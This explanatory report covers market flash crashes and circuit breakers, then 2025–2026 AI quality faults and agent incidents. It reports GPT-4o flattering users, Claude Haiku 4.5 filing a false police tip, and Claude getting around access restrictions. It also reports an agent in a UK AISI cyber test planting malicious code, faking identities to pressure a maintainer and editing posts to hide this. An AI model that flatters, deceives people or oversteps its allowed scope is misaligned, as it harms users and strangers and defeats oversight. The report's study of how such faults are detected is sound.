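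Some trading remained disorderly after the pause. Since the E-mini and SPY both follow the S&P 500, traders normally buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other, which keeps their prices together. For about three minutes from 2:46:30, the E-mini was cheaper by at least five index points, or $250 per contract. A clock error, which caused most of an apparent gap between two markets on Brexit night, is unlikely to explain this one because both CME and the Nasdaq exchange set their clocks by GPS.

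Aldrich and colleagues suspect that the firms that usually close such gaps had reached their risk limits. During the long fall, these firms could keep buying cheap E-minis and selling SPY, but had few chances to reverse those trades. By Menkveld and Yueshen's timing, the two prices had diverged a minute before the pause, so the pause did not start the divergence. But for eight minutes after the pause, offers for SPY on Nasdaq did not show their normal response, within milliseconds, to E-mini price changes.

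CME could stop all E-mini trading because the contract trades nowhere else. NYSE had its own mechanism that slowed trading in a single stock after a sharp move, but other exchanges kept trading that stock. Some people told the regulators that the NYSE mechanism made the crash worse by sending orders to places with even fewer buyers. Others thought it gave buyers time to arrive.

### Months to explain five seconds

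The CME system needed only the E-mini's latest price and waiting orders, not information about who was selling or whether the fall was justified. Explaining the crash required records from thousands of products, covering millions of trades and hundreds of millions of data points. The CFTC and SEC noted that although trading took place in microseconds, collecting these records was neither standardised nor fully automated.

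The preliminary report came out 12 days after the crash. It described the large seller's activity without naming the company, but staff could not yet completely rule out a typing error, hacking or terrorism. The final report followed on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, and an advisory committee made its recommendations in February 2011, according to the release dates in CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Aldrich and colleagues did not describe the late SPY reports until 2016.

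The final report contained no specific proposals for preventing another crash, which surprised some traders. But regulators had acted before they had a full explanation. In the preliminary report, they said they expected exchanges to propose automatic pauses for individual shares, so that trading in a share could stop before its price fell to a cent. During such pauses in August 2015, people who needed current prices could not see them.

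## The share-price crash of August 2015 and the sterling crash of October 2016

After the 2010 crash, American exchanges introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares and funds. The first market-wide test of these pauses came on Monday 24 August 2015, after worries about global growth had pushed markets abroad down by 3% to 5%. American shares fell steeply in the first five minutes of trading and then partly recovered. The S&P 500 index greatly understated the fall because it still counted many shares at Friday's closing price.

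Fourteen months later, the pound lost almost 9% against the dollar in under a minute. A futures contract that some currency dealers used to gauge the pound's value stopped trading partway through the fall.

### An index that mixed Monday's prices with Friday's

Suppose every share in an index has fallen by 10% since Friday, but only half of them, by weight, have opened. The index combines a 10% fall in one half with no change in the other, so it shows a fall of 5%. If a fraction s of the weight is stale and the shares that have opened are down by d on average, then

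displayed fall = (1 − s) × d.

Stale inputs can also make an index move the wrong way. If the market recovers from a 10% loss to a 6% loss while the share of stale prices in the index shrinks from a half to a tenth, the loss the index displays grows from 5% to 5.4%. Anyone watching the index would think prices were still falling.

Anyone who knows s can correct the error by dividing the displayed fall by 1 − s. But this assumes that the unopened shares have fallen as far as the others, which is doubtful if the shares with the most sellers take longest to open.

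On 24 August, Nasdaq opened its shares electronically at 9:30 a.m. Eastern time. The NYSE relies partly on people to set opening prices, especially on volatile days. It had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 and 86% by 9:45, according to an SEC staff research note excerpted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Investors were already trading the delayed shares elsewhere, but the S&P 500 index used prices only from the exchange where each company was listed. Themis Trading had warned in 2011 that this method left out about three trades in four (*Phantom Indexes Finally Addressed*, 2015).

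| Measure | Largest fall from Friday's close |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 index, as published | 5.2% |
| E-mini futures on the index | 7% |
| SPY, the largest fund tracking the index | 7.8% |
| SPY's holdings, valued at the latest trade on any exchange | 8% |

The value of SPY's holdings is close to an ideal evidence benchmark. If that value and the index hit their lows at about the same time, the formula gives s = 1 − 5.2/8, so about 35% of the index was stale. This is plausible because at 9:35 the NYSE had not yet opened trading in companies worth 47% of its part of the index, while Nasdaq's part had no such delay.

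The error disabled a safeguard that pauses all American share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%. SPY's holdings passed that threshold but the published index never did, so the pause did not happen. Whether it would have helped is debatable, but stale prices should not have prevented it.

### Which prices were current

Traders could use futures and funds as a guide instead of the index, but these had problems too. The E-mini fell to its overnight limit of 5% below Friday's close and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30, so it could not show how much further shares were likely to fall at the open. After trading began, it was at one point 1.66% cheaper than the shares it represented, according to an analysis by the asset manager BlackRock.

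The prices of funds tracking the same index diverged. In the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), consultants compared three funds that follow the S&P 500. SPY and a Vanguard fund stayed fairly close to the E-mini, but BlackRock's fund, IVV, moved far from it. Trading in IVV was paused twice, and between the pauses the gap between its buying and selling prices reached more than 250 times the average. The E-mini and SPY were therefore reasonable guides once the market had opened, but a trader watching IVV would have been badly misled.

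Some funds' prices strayed even further from the value of what they owned. Shares in one fund, which gives equal weight to every S&P 500 company, traded below $50, although an analyst quoted in InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs* said the value of its holdings never dropped below $71 per fund share.

### Why some fund prices collapsed

Dealers normally prevent such gaps because they can profit from them. If a fund costs $50 and its holdings are worth $71, a dealer can buy the fund, sell the shares it holds, and later swap the fund for those shares. To do this safely, the dealer needs to know what the holdings are worth, be able to trade both them and the fund, and be confident that the exchange won't cancel one of the trades afterwards. If it cancelled the purchase of the fund, the dealer would owe shares while their prices were rebounding.

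At the SEC's *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016), BlackRock's Hubert De Jesus said that all three conditions had broken down that morning. Late openings obscured the value of the holdings, and pauses blocked trading. Exchanges had cancelled thousands of trades after the 2010 crash, and dealers could not be sure which trades the exchanges would cancel this time.

Each trading pause lasted at least five minutes and began when a security's price moved outside a permitted band. There were 1,278 pauses that day, including 1,058 in 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. An SEC official told the committee that more than half were repeat pauses in the same securities and that more than half came while the market was recovering. The pauses slowed the rebound as well as the earlier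 fall.

The rules for restarting trade probably caused many of the repeated pauses. NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists most of these products, limited how far a price could move in the auction that ended a pause. If there were too many sellers at the lowest permitted price, the unfilled orders went into ordinary trading and could set off another pause. Many firms also had to restart their pricing systems by hand after each pause, and lacked the staff to do so hundreds of times.

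Another measure intended to help had reduced the information available before trading started. The NYSE had suspended a requirement to publish estimated opening prices so that shares would open faster. Many opened late anyway, and dealers then had neither an opening price nor an estimate of one.

BlackRock treated this missing information as a major cause of the trouble. The NYSE's report, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), disagreed, calling the late openings "at most, a secondary factor" in fund prices. It cited QQQ, a fund that holds only Nasdaq-listed companies. Their shares all opened at 9:30, yet QQQ traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37.

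BlackRock sells funds and the NYSE runs openings, so each had a reason to favor its own explanation. The NYSE is more convincing on this point. IVV and the Vanguard fund owned the same shares, so late openings cannot explain why only one of them was mispriced, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no trading pause. SEC staff found that products that normally trade heavily for their size held up better, which suggests that the missing prices did the most harm to products that already had few dealers.

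Dealers told the NYSE that they had wanted to buy more as prices fell. They said they held back partly because of the limits on futures, the pauses in related securities, and the fear that a market-wide pause would trap them. A safeguard could therefore discourage buyers even if it was never triggered. About 80% fewer SPY shares were on offer at the best prices than in July.

### Less than a minute in the life of the pound

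On 7 October 2016, the pound began to crash just after midnight in London, when trading in sterling is usually thin. The times below are from *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Prices are from a Thomson Reuters trading platform unless otherwise stated.

| British time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | The pound is at $1.2600 |
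| 00:07:11 | It reaches $1.2494 |
| 00:07:15 | It reaches $1.24, and CME pauses sterling futures for ten seconds |
| 00:07:29 | Futures hit their daily limit of $1.2217 and cannot trade lower |
| 00:07:34 | The pound reaches $1.20, and several platforms run out of buy orders |
| 00:07:41 | The lowest trade takes place, at $1.1491 |
| 00:09:29 | CME halts futures for two minutes |
| 00:11:57 | CME pauses futures for another ten seconds |
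| About 00:20 | The pound settles about 2.2% below its starting level |

The first eight seconds were fast but orderly. Traders exchanged about £252 million against the dollar on the Reuters platform, mostly by selling pounds, and the gap between buying and selling prices hardly changed. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, by Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace of the Bank of England, estimates that the night's selling would normally lower the pound by between 1.03% and 2.87%. The initial fall of 1.8%, up to 00:07:15, is within that range, but the full fall was far larger. Something other than the volume of sales must have made the later fall so large, most likely the disappearance of buyers.

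The pause in futures trading could have driven some dealers away. Suppose a dealer's computer uses the latest futures price to set the price it offers for pounds. When a customer sells pounds to the dealer, the computer immediately sells futures, so a further fall in the pound costs the dealer little. Once futures stop trading, the dealer can neither check the price nor hedge the risk, and may sensibly offer a much lower price or none at all. Other dealers who set their prices by watching this one may then do the same.

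Futures were little help after the ten-second pause either, because they soon hit their lower price limit. For the next two minutes, a futures price of $1.2217 meant only that the pound was worth that much or less. At 00:07:41 it was seven cents above the price on Reuters. Some futures trades were still taking place, so the price was not stale, but a computer that treated it as the going rate would have been just as wrong as if it were.

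The BIS report concludes that the pause may have made the crash worse, but could not separate its effect from that of the fall just before it. The gap between buying and selling prices began to widen at about 00:07:14, a second before the pause, so the order of events doesn't settle the question. Another possible explanation is that banks which had sold certain currency options needed to sell pounds as the price dropped, most of all as it fell through $1.24, the level it reached when futures trading paused. Together, options hedging and customers' automatic orders could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion, while only a little over £2 billion changed hands on Reuters and CME in the ten minutes around the crash.

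Britain's financial regulator found more direct evidence that dealers left. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) examined about 30,000 derivatives trades made outside exchanges. Dealers' activity fell from a normal £32 million a second to £0.2 million. The normal figure is an average over the whole day, so part of the drop reflects the late hour. But dealers' share of trading also collapsed, while the share of hedge funds and other firms rose from 35% to 98%. The regulator estimated that trouble spreading back and forth between these derivatives and the pound made the pound 12% harder to trade. This supports the general idea that markets rely on one another for prices and hedges, although these derivatives were not the futures that CME paused.

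### No official low

Nobody could say exactly how far the pound had fallen, because currencies trade on many platforms and directly between banks, with no combined public record. The lowest Reuters trade was at $1.1491, but other platforms reported lower ones. Some traders later agreed to cancel trades or change their prices, which altered the record.

The lack of an agreed low mattered because some contracts depend on the lowest price reached. If an option becomes worthless when the pound touches $1.14, its owner and the bank that sold it have opposite interests in whether trades at or below that price count. Market participants told the BIS investigators that they had not agreed on a common low because they feared breaking competition or conduct rules. An analyst measuring lag would have a similar problem, since the benchmark depends on which platform's trades are included.

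### Pausing one market or all of them

On both days, a safeguard cut off price information that people in other markets depended on. CME's pause may have protected futures traders, but it left currency dealers without a reference price. The best defense of pauses is that they also give buyers time to return, as the five-second E-mini pause in 2010 seems to have done.

Stronger evidence for that reply comes from March 2020, when falls early in the pandemic triggered the market-wide pause four times. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that price quotes became steadier after trading resumed and that every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges also found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Both groups represent the industry that runs the pauses. The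 index fell further after all four pauses, but the disorder of 2015 did not recur.

One likely reason is that these pauses stopped shares and options together. CME halted the related futures by hand about a minute later, after hearing the news on a conference call. As a result, few people were trading without their usual reference price. But shares kept trading during the E-mini pause of 2010, so stopping everything at once may not always be necessary.

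After August 2015, the index's publisher also improved it by using prices from all exchanges during the day. On 16 March 2020, the index crossed the 7% threshold one second after the open, before the vast majority of its companies had opened on their home exchanges. Under the old method, with 80% of the index stale, the remaining shares would have had to fall by 35% to trigger the pause.

Futures rules took longer to change. In March 2020 the E-mini again reached its 5% limit before three of the four market-wide pauses, so share traders could not tell whether a 7% fall was coming. That October CME raised the limit to 7% and began reopening futures five minutes before shares after a pause, to give share traders a current price.

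The NYSE stopped accepting stop-loss orders and began publishing information about unmatched orders right up to the time each share starts trading. NYSE Arca widened the price limits in its auctions and now automatically extends a trading pause if too many orders remain unmatched.

Exchanges also changed how they set the price bands for shares that open without a trade. They had used the midpoint between the first buying and selling offers, which could be far from a sensible price. According to Global X, a fund provider, they now use the previous day's close. The close is more reliable but older, so it may be out of date after a sharp overnight fall. This may be why 31 shares and funds paused within 30 seconds of opening on 9 and 12 March 2020. However, 15 of them had opened with a trade, so their bands already came from that day's prices.

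## Faulty AI model updates that the main metrics missed

The S&P 500 index understated the crash of August 2015 because it still counted Friday's prices. AI companies' metrics can miss a fault even when they are up to date, because they measure something else or because the fault affects only some users. Several times in 2025 and 2026, users noticed that a model had got worse while its developer's main metrics looked normal. Some of these faults were not serious enough to count as AI incidents, but the companies published unusually detailed accounts of them.

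### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how ChatGPT wrote affirmations in praise of hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

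Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts) generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small sample of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers who talked to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update.

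OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its first statement on 29 April and a fuller account on 2 May.

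The problem was therefore recognized three days after the start and reported publicly two days later. The first sign of it had appeared before the start, in the testers' remarks.

### Why ratings can rise as answers get worse

The update was partly trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which OpenAI added as a new reward signal. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The new signal and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

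A made-up example shows how the ratings can mislead. Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot about a business plan, and 70 of the plans are good and 30 are bad. An honest model praises the good plans and criticises the bad ones. If 80% of people who receive praise give a thumbs-up, and 40% of those who receive criticism do, the honest model gets 56 + 12 = 68 thumbs-ups. A model that praises every plan gets 80, so its approval rating is 12 points higher even though it has given 30 people bad advice.

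Those 30 people rate the answer before they try the plan, so their ratings can't reflect what happens when they do. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The A/B test could not correct this error because it relied on similar information. It measured thumbs-ups, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, all of which can favour a flattering model. Likewise, the television networks' agreement about Florida in 2000 added little evidence because they relied on similar information. OpenAI has not published the A/B results, so it is unclear how much approval rose, or whether the thumbs-ups alone caused the increase.

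Only the expert testers had noticed anything wrong, and OpenAI later decided that it should have listened to them. But a remark that a model feels slightly off is weak evidence if testers say the same about most updates. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the preceding year, but it gave no figures on how often testers make such remarks. After the incident, the company promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

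### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

Every ChatGPT user with GPT-4o got the same sycophantic model. A few months later, faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models affected a changing minority of requests and took weeks to find. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025.

| Fault | Start | Requests affected | Fix |
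|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of those to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
| Stray characters and broken code in answers | 25 August | Some to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and to Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 2 September |
| Most probable next word sometimes dropped | 25 or 26 August | Some to Haiku 3.5, and possibly to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

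The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature for handling very long texts. It stayed small for more than three weeks. Then, on 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread requests across servers accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones, and the worst hour came on 31 August.

About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. That figure is much higher than 16% because a person who sends many messages has many chances to encounter a fault. At the original rate of 0.8%, someone sending 45 randomly routed messages would have about a 30% chance of encountering it at least once. But routing was "sticky", meaning that after one message went to a wrong server, later ones in the conversation usually did too. Some users therefore had a long run of poor answers while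 others had none.

The second fault occasionally made the model give a high probability to words that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison quoted an early notice from Anthropic about a faulty software rollout that affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. The dates of that rollout match the second fault. If it was the same fault, engineers reversed the change for the Opus models on 28 August but left it running on Sonnet 4 for five more days.

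The third fault affected how the model picked tokens (words or parts of words). A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. Anthropic spread this calculation over several chips, and some steps used more precise numbers than others. These steps could produce different results for which token ranked highest, so the system sometimes discarded the most probable token. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second problem, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut returned completely wrong results, but only for some model settings and some numbers of requests processed together.

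### Why nobody saw the pattern

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Some of the reports may have been part of that variation, since the only fault at the time affected fewer than one request in 100. The company opened an investigation in late August, as the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

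By then the three faults overlapped. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia. The second and third faults affected only the Google chips, and neither affected customers who reached Claude through other companies' platforms. Two people could therefore send the same question to the same model and get answers of very different quality. The third fault was erratic even on one machine, and could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic wrote that the combined reports looked like "random, inconsistent degradation". When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not connect them with that day's routing change.

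Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem too. The company thought this was partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. If Claude writes a faulty line of code and then corrects it, a test that checks only the final program records a success, even though the user had to wait and may have seen the error. The evaluations were also noisy, so small drops in a score were hard to tell from chance.

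Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search because they limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Evidence of the first fault could have existed from 5 August without anyone being allowed to look at it, so an investigator who measures the delay from that date assumes access that the engineers did not have. A user who submits a bad conversation both warns engineers of a problem and lets them examine the conversation.

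*Model output quality* (2025), a log on Anthropic's public status page, shows that the company diagnosed the faults gradually. On 9 September it described two faults that it had fixed, and was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later it added that one of the two had also affected Opus 3. The fix came 30 days after the first fault began, the first public explanation after 35 days and the full account after 43.

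Anthropic finds ordinary outages far sooner. On 16 June 2026, requests to its Sonnet and Opus models began failing at 17:23 UTC, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) puts the first public notice at 17:29, six minutes later. The delay was 16 minutes for an outage on 24 August and seven minutes for one on 22 September, according to two Anthropic notices that are both titled *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). The failure rate in June reached about 10%, a smaller share of requests than was affected in the worst hour of August 2025, but the outage was easier to detect because a failed request returns an error code that a computer can count at once. By contrast, somebody has to judge whether an answer is poor, because it reaches the user in the same form as a good one.

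### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. Six months later, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced the complaints to three changes.

The first change was deliberate: on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. In internal tests, the lower setting had made Claude slightly less intelligent and the delays much shorter. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on the new default. People often keep default settings without choosing them, but a company could easily read this as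 acceptance. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April after more complaints.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every later turn, so Claude gradually lost track of why it had made earlier decisions. Users saw Claude forget things and repeat itself. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions when engineers tried to reproduce it. They fixed it on 10 April.

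The third change, on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to keep its text short. Weeks of internal tests had found no problem. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider range of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. They withdrew the line on 20 April.

A three-point drop is easy to miss. If a model solves 80% of the 500 tasks in a test, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points from chance alone. For a three-point drop to equal two standard deviations, each run would need about 1,400 tasks, or fewer if engineers compared the two versions task by task.

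### Was detection faster in 2026?

The table includes only the first of Anthropic's three 2025 faults because it lasted longest. Most of the recognition dates are the dates of the fixes, so staff may have understood the problems somewhat earlier.

| Fault | Start | First trace | Recognition | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | Testers' remarks before release | 27 April | 29 April |
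| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Possibly complaints in early August | By 4 September | 9 September |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | Complaints soon afterwards | By 7 April | 23 April |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Date not published | By 10 April | 23 April |
| Claude Code, shorter text | 16 April 2026 | Date not published | By 20 April | 23 April |
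| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 3 September 2026 or later | Complaints after release | By 12 September | 12 September |

The three Claude Code changes lasted 34, 15 and four days, but this decline doesn't necessarily show rapid improvement. Engineers found the third while already investigating the other two, and the first was a trade-off that Anthropic was slow to abandon rather than a hidden bug. It took 50 days from the first change to the full account, a week longer than in 2025.

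Anthropic wrote that it could immediately confirm that the systems running the models were unaffected, whereas in 2025 faults in those systems took weeks to find. The 2026 faults were in the surrounding software that gives the model its instructions and manages its memory of the conversation, so a test that sends questions straight to the model would miss them. Anthropic then promised longer trial periods, more gradual releases and a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also said more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public, a step OpenAI had taken the previous October for its own programming tool, Codex.

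The company also tested whether an AI reviewer could have caught the memory bug before release. When given all the relevant code, its newer model, Opus 4.7, found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew that the code contained a bug, and they did not report how many harmless changes the reviewer would also have flagged.

OpenAI also fixed faults fairly quickly that September. Vaughan's *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI* (2026) dates the model's release to 3 September 2026. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) reports that the head of Codex had announced fixes for several faults by 12 September. Some misconfigured servers had measurably lowered quality for a small share of traffic. An optional experiment, which had reached roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users, could make the model stop early or reply to old messages. Some "skills",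 saved instructions that users had written for earlier models, also ran too often or kept Astra from checking its work. Astra users can have had these problems for nine days at most. OpenAI found the faults by working with some of the people affected, so it seems to have acted quickly more because of how it handled complaints than because it had better metrics.

### How far to trust complaints

People complain about AI models all the time, and Willison said in 2025 that complaints of declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. Investigating every complaint would waste a lot of work, and a company that withdrew an update whenever users complained could hardly release anything.

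OpenAI's investigation of Codex in autumn 2025 gives some idea of the work involved. Complaints increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September, although staff saw no sign of trouble in their main metrics or their own use. OpenAI assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time. They removed more than 60 switches for optional features, re-examined over 100 code changes and tested each recent version of the program. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that they had found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

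They did find smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Usage had also changed. In a growing share of sessions, Codex replaced the conversation with a summary to free up space, and accuracy fell with each summary. Users who noticed worse results could have been right even though the model had not changed.

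User complaints could be right even when a metric appeared to contradict them. Some users complained that tasks were taking much longer, while OpenAI's measurements showed faster response times. In a few of the sessions that engineers examined, the model was retrying tasks and allowing more time for each attempt, so the whole task could take longer even if each response was quick.

Published cases probably make complaints look more reliable than they are, because companies have little reason to publish investigations that found nothing. The Codex report is a partial exception. Users are better at noticing a problem than at explaining it. The programmer Armin Ronacher let Astra work on a project for 35 hours, using about four billion tokens, and got nothing of value. He later ran into the same problems in ordinary programming. No one could tell from his experience alone whether the model,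 the servers or his own setup was responsible.

A specific complaint is stronger evidence of a fault than a vague one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a fault is present this week. If a vague post that Claude has become stupid is twice as likely in a week with a fault as in one without, it raises the chance to about 10%. A Thai word in the middle of an English answer is very unlikely unless something is broken. If a report of one is 100 times as likely with a fault, it raises the chance to 84%. These numbers are invented, but this difference in strength explains why both companies credited detailed reports in particular. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI redesigned its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware involved, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

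Dismissing complaints can also alienate customers. Fortune (2026) reported that some Claude Code customers cancelled their subscriptions in spring 2026 and felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, acknowledged that two months of complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

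When the possible harm is severe, a few reports can justify an investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated what it called "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company traced most of the deletions to a mistake the model could make when it had full access to a computer without the usual protections. So few cases would barely have changed an average over all sessions.

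## AI agents' unintended actions on real systems in 2026

The people who lost files to GPT-5.6 knew which program had deleted them. An AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps, can also affect strangers who don't know that AI is involved. Its developer records what the agent did but may have no reason to read the record.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

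Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers four kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on access to data, and got around restrictions in its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considered the real-world impact minimal, and the behaviour much less serious than the computer break-ins it had disclosed over the summer.

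Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to. But the Philadelphia Police Department released a statement the same day that gave dates for one of the cases. Anthropic had told the police that it was testing a model by having it interact with randomly selected websites, according to KYW Newsradio's *PPD receives false unsolved homicide report from Anthropic AI model* (2026). The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented example tasks for each page and performed them. On the department's page for unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form with a made-up sighting of someone who matched the description.

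An Anthropic AI model submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, according to WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, a story from ABC Audio. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police objected to a "two-month delay" that they called "unacceptable", though by their own dates 81 days passed between the tip and Anthropic's notification. PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) also reported their objection.

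Both sides had a trace of the incident from the first night. The police had the message, but it read like a tip from a member of the public, with a vague sighting and a request to get in touch. Nothing in the text that Anthropic later published suggested that a machine had written it. Officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so the filter may have reacted to something unrelated to AI. The filter kept a false lead away from detectives, but it also made it less likely that anyone would read the message and wonder who had sent it. Even an officer who became suspicious would have had little reason to call Anthropic.

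Anthropic had the transcript of everything the model wrote and did, which would have shown that the model had no knowledge of the murder. But the model's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and sending anything destructive. They did not ban submitting a form, so a reviewer who checked the transcript against that list could easily have passed it. To see the problem, the reviewer had to notice what this form was for. An automatic score might even have counted the tip as a success, because the model had set itself a task and completed it.

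Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days, and another nine passed between its discovery and the call to the police. A legal deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only those nine days. The police did not explain in their statement what led Anthropic to the transcript on 28 September, so it is unclear whether Anthropic found it through a monitor, a search or chance.

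### The AI Security Institute's test

A week after the false tip, agents in a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began to act against real people. The test measured how well models could attack computer systems, and each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

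Between 25 and 28 July, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It submitted the code as a pull request, a proposed change that a project maintainer must approve. It then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The agent also sent messages to other people and left public notes for agents working on the same challenge.

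AISI first noticed a problem on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, which hides where traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It published its account on 4 August. The detection delay can only be estimated at roughly three days, because AISI gives the day the behaviour began but not the hour, and gives the time of the alert only as "morning".

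Some outsiders became suspicious before the alert or at about the same time. A maintainer refused the code. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI gives no times for these events, but the agent was still running when it responded to the challenge. The challenge therefore came no later than about an hour after the alert, and it may have come days earlier.

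The maintainer could see that the code was bad but not who was behind it, because the accounts were fake. AISI knew it was running agents with internet access but was not watching the project. AISI made the connection and notified GitHub, which hosts the project. If the outsiders had known whom to contact, they could have reported their suspicions, and the test might have ended sooner.

The alert also depended on how the agent sent its traffic. If it had used an ordinary connection throughout, the same monitoring might have raised no alarm while the fake accounts kept posting. AISI acknowledged that this was general security monitoring and that the evaluation itself was not monitored as it ran. It also found that in a number of runs the prompt had wrongly led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within the rules. A check for that mistake could have given an earlier warning,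 although the agent also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees with AISI on the main facts. It counts nine runs with out-of-scope actions among the 43 that used Mythos 5. AISI counts ten because it includes one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When an agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

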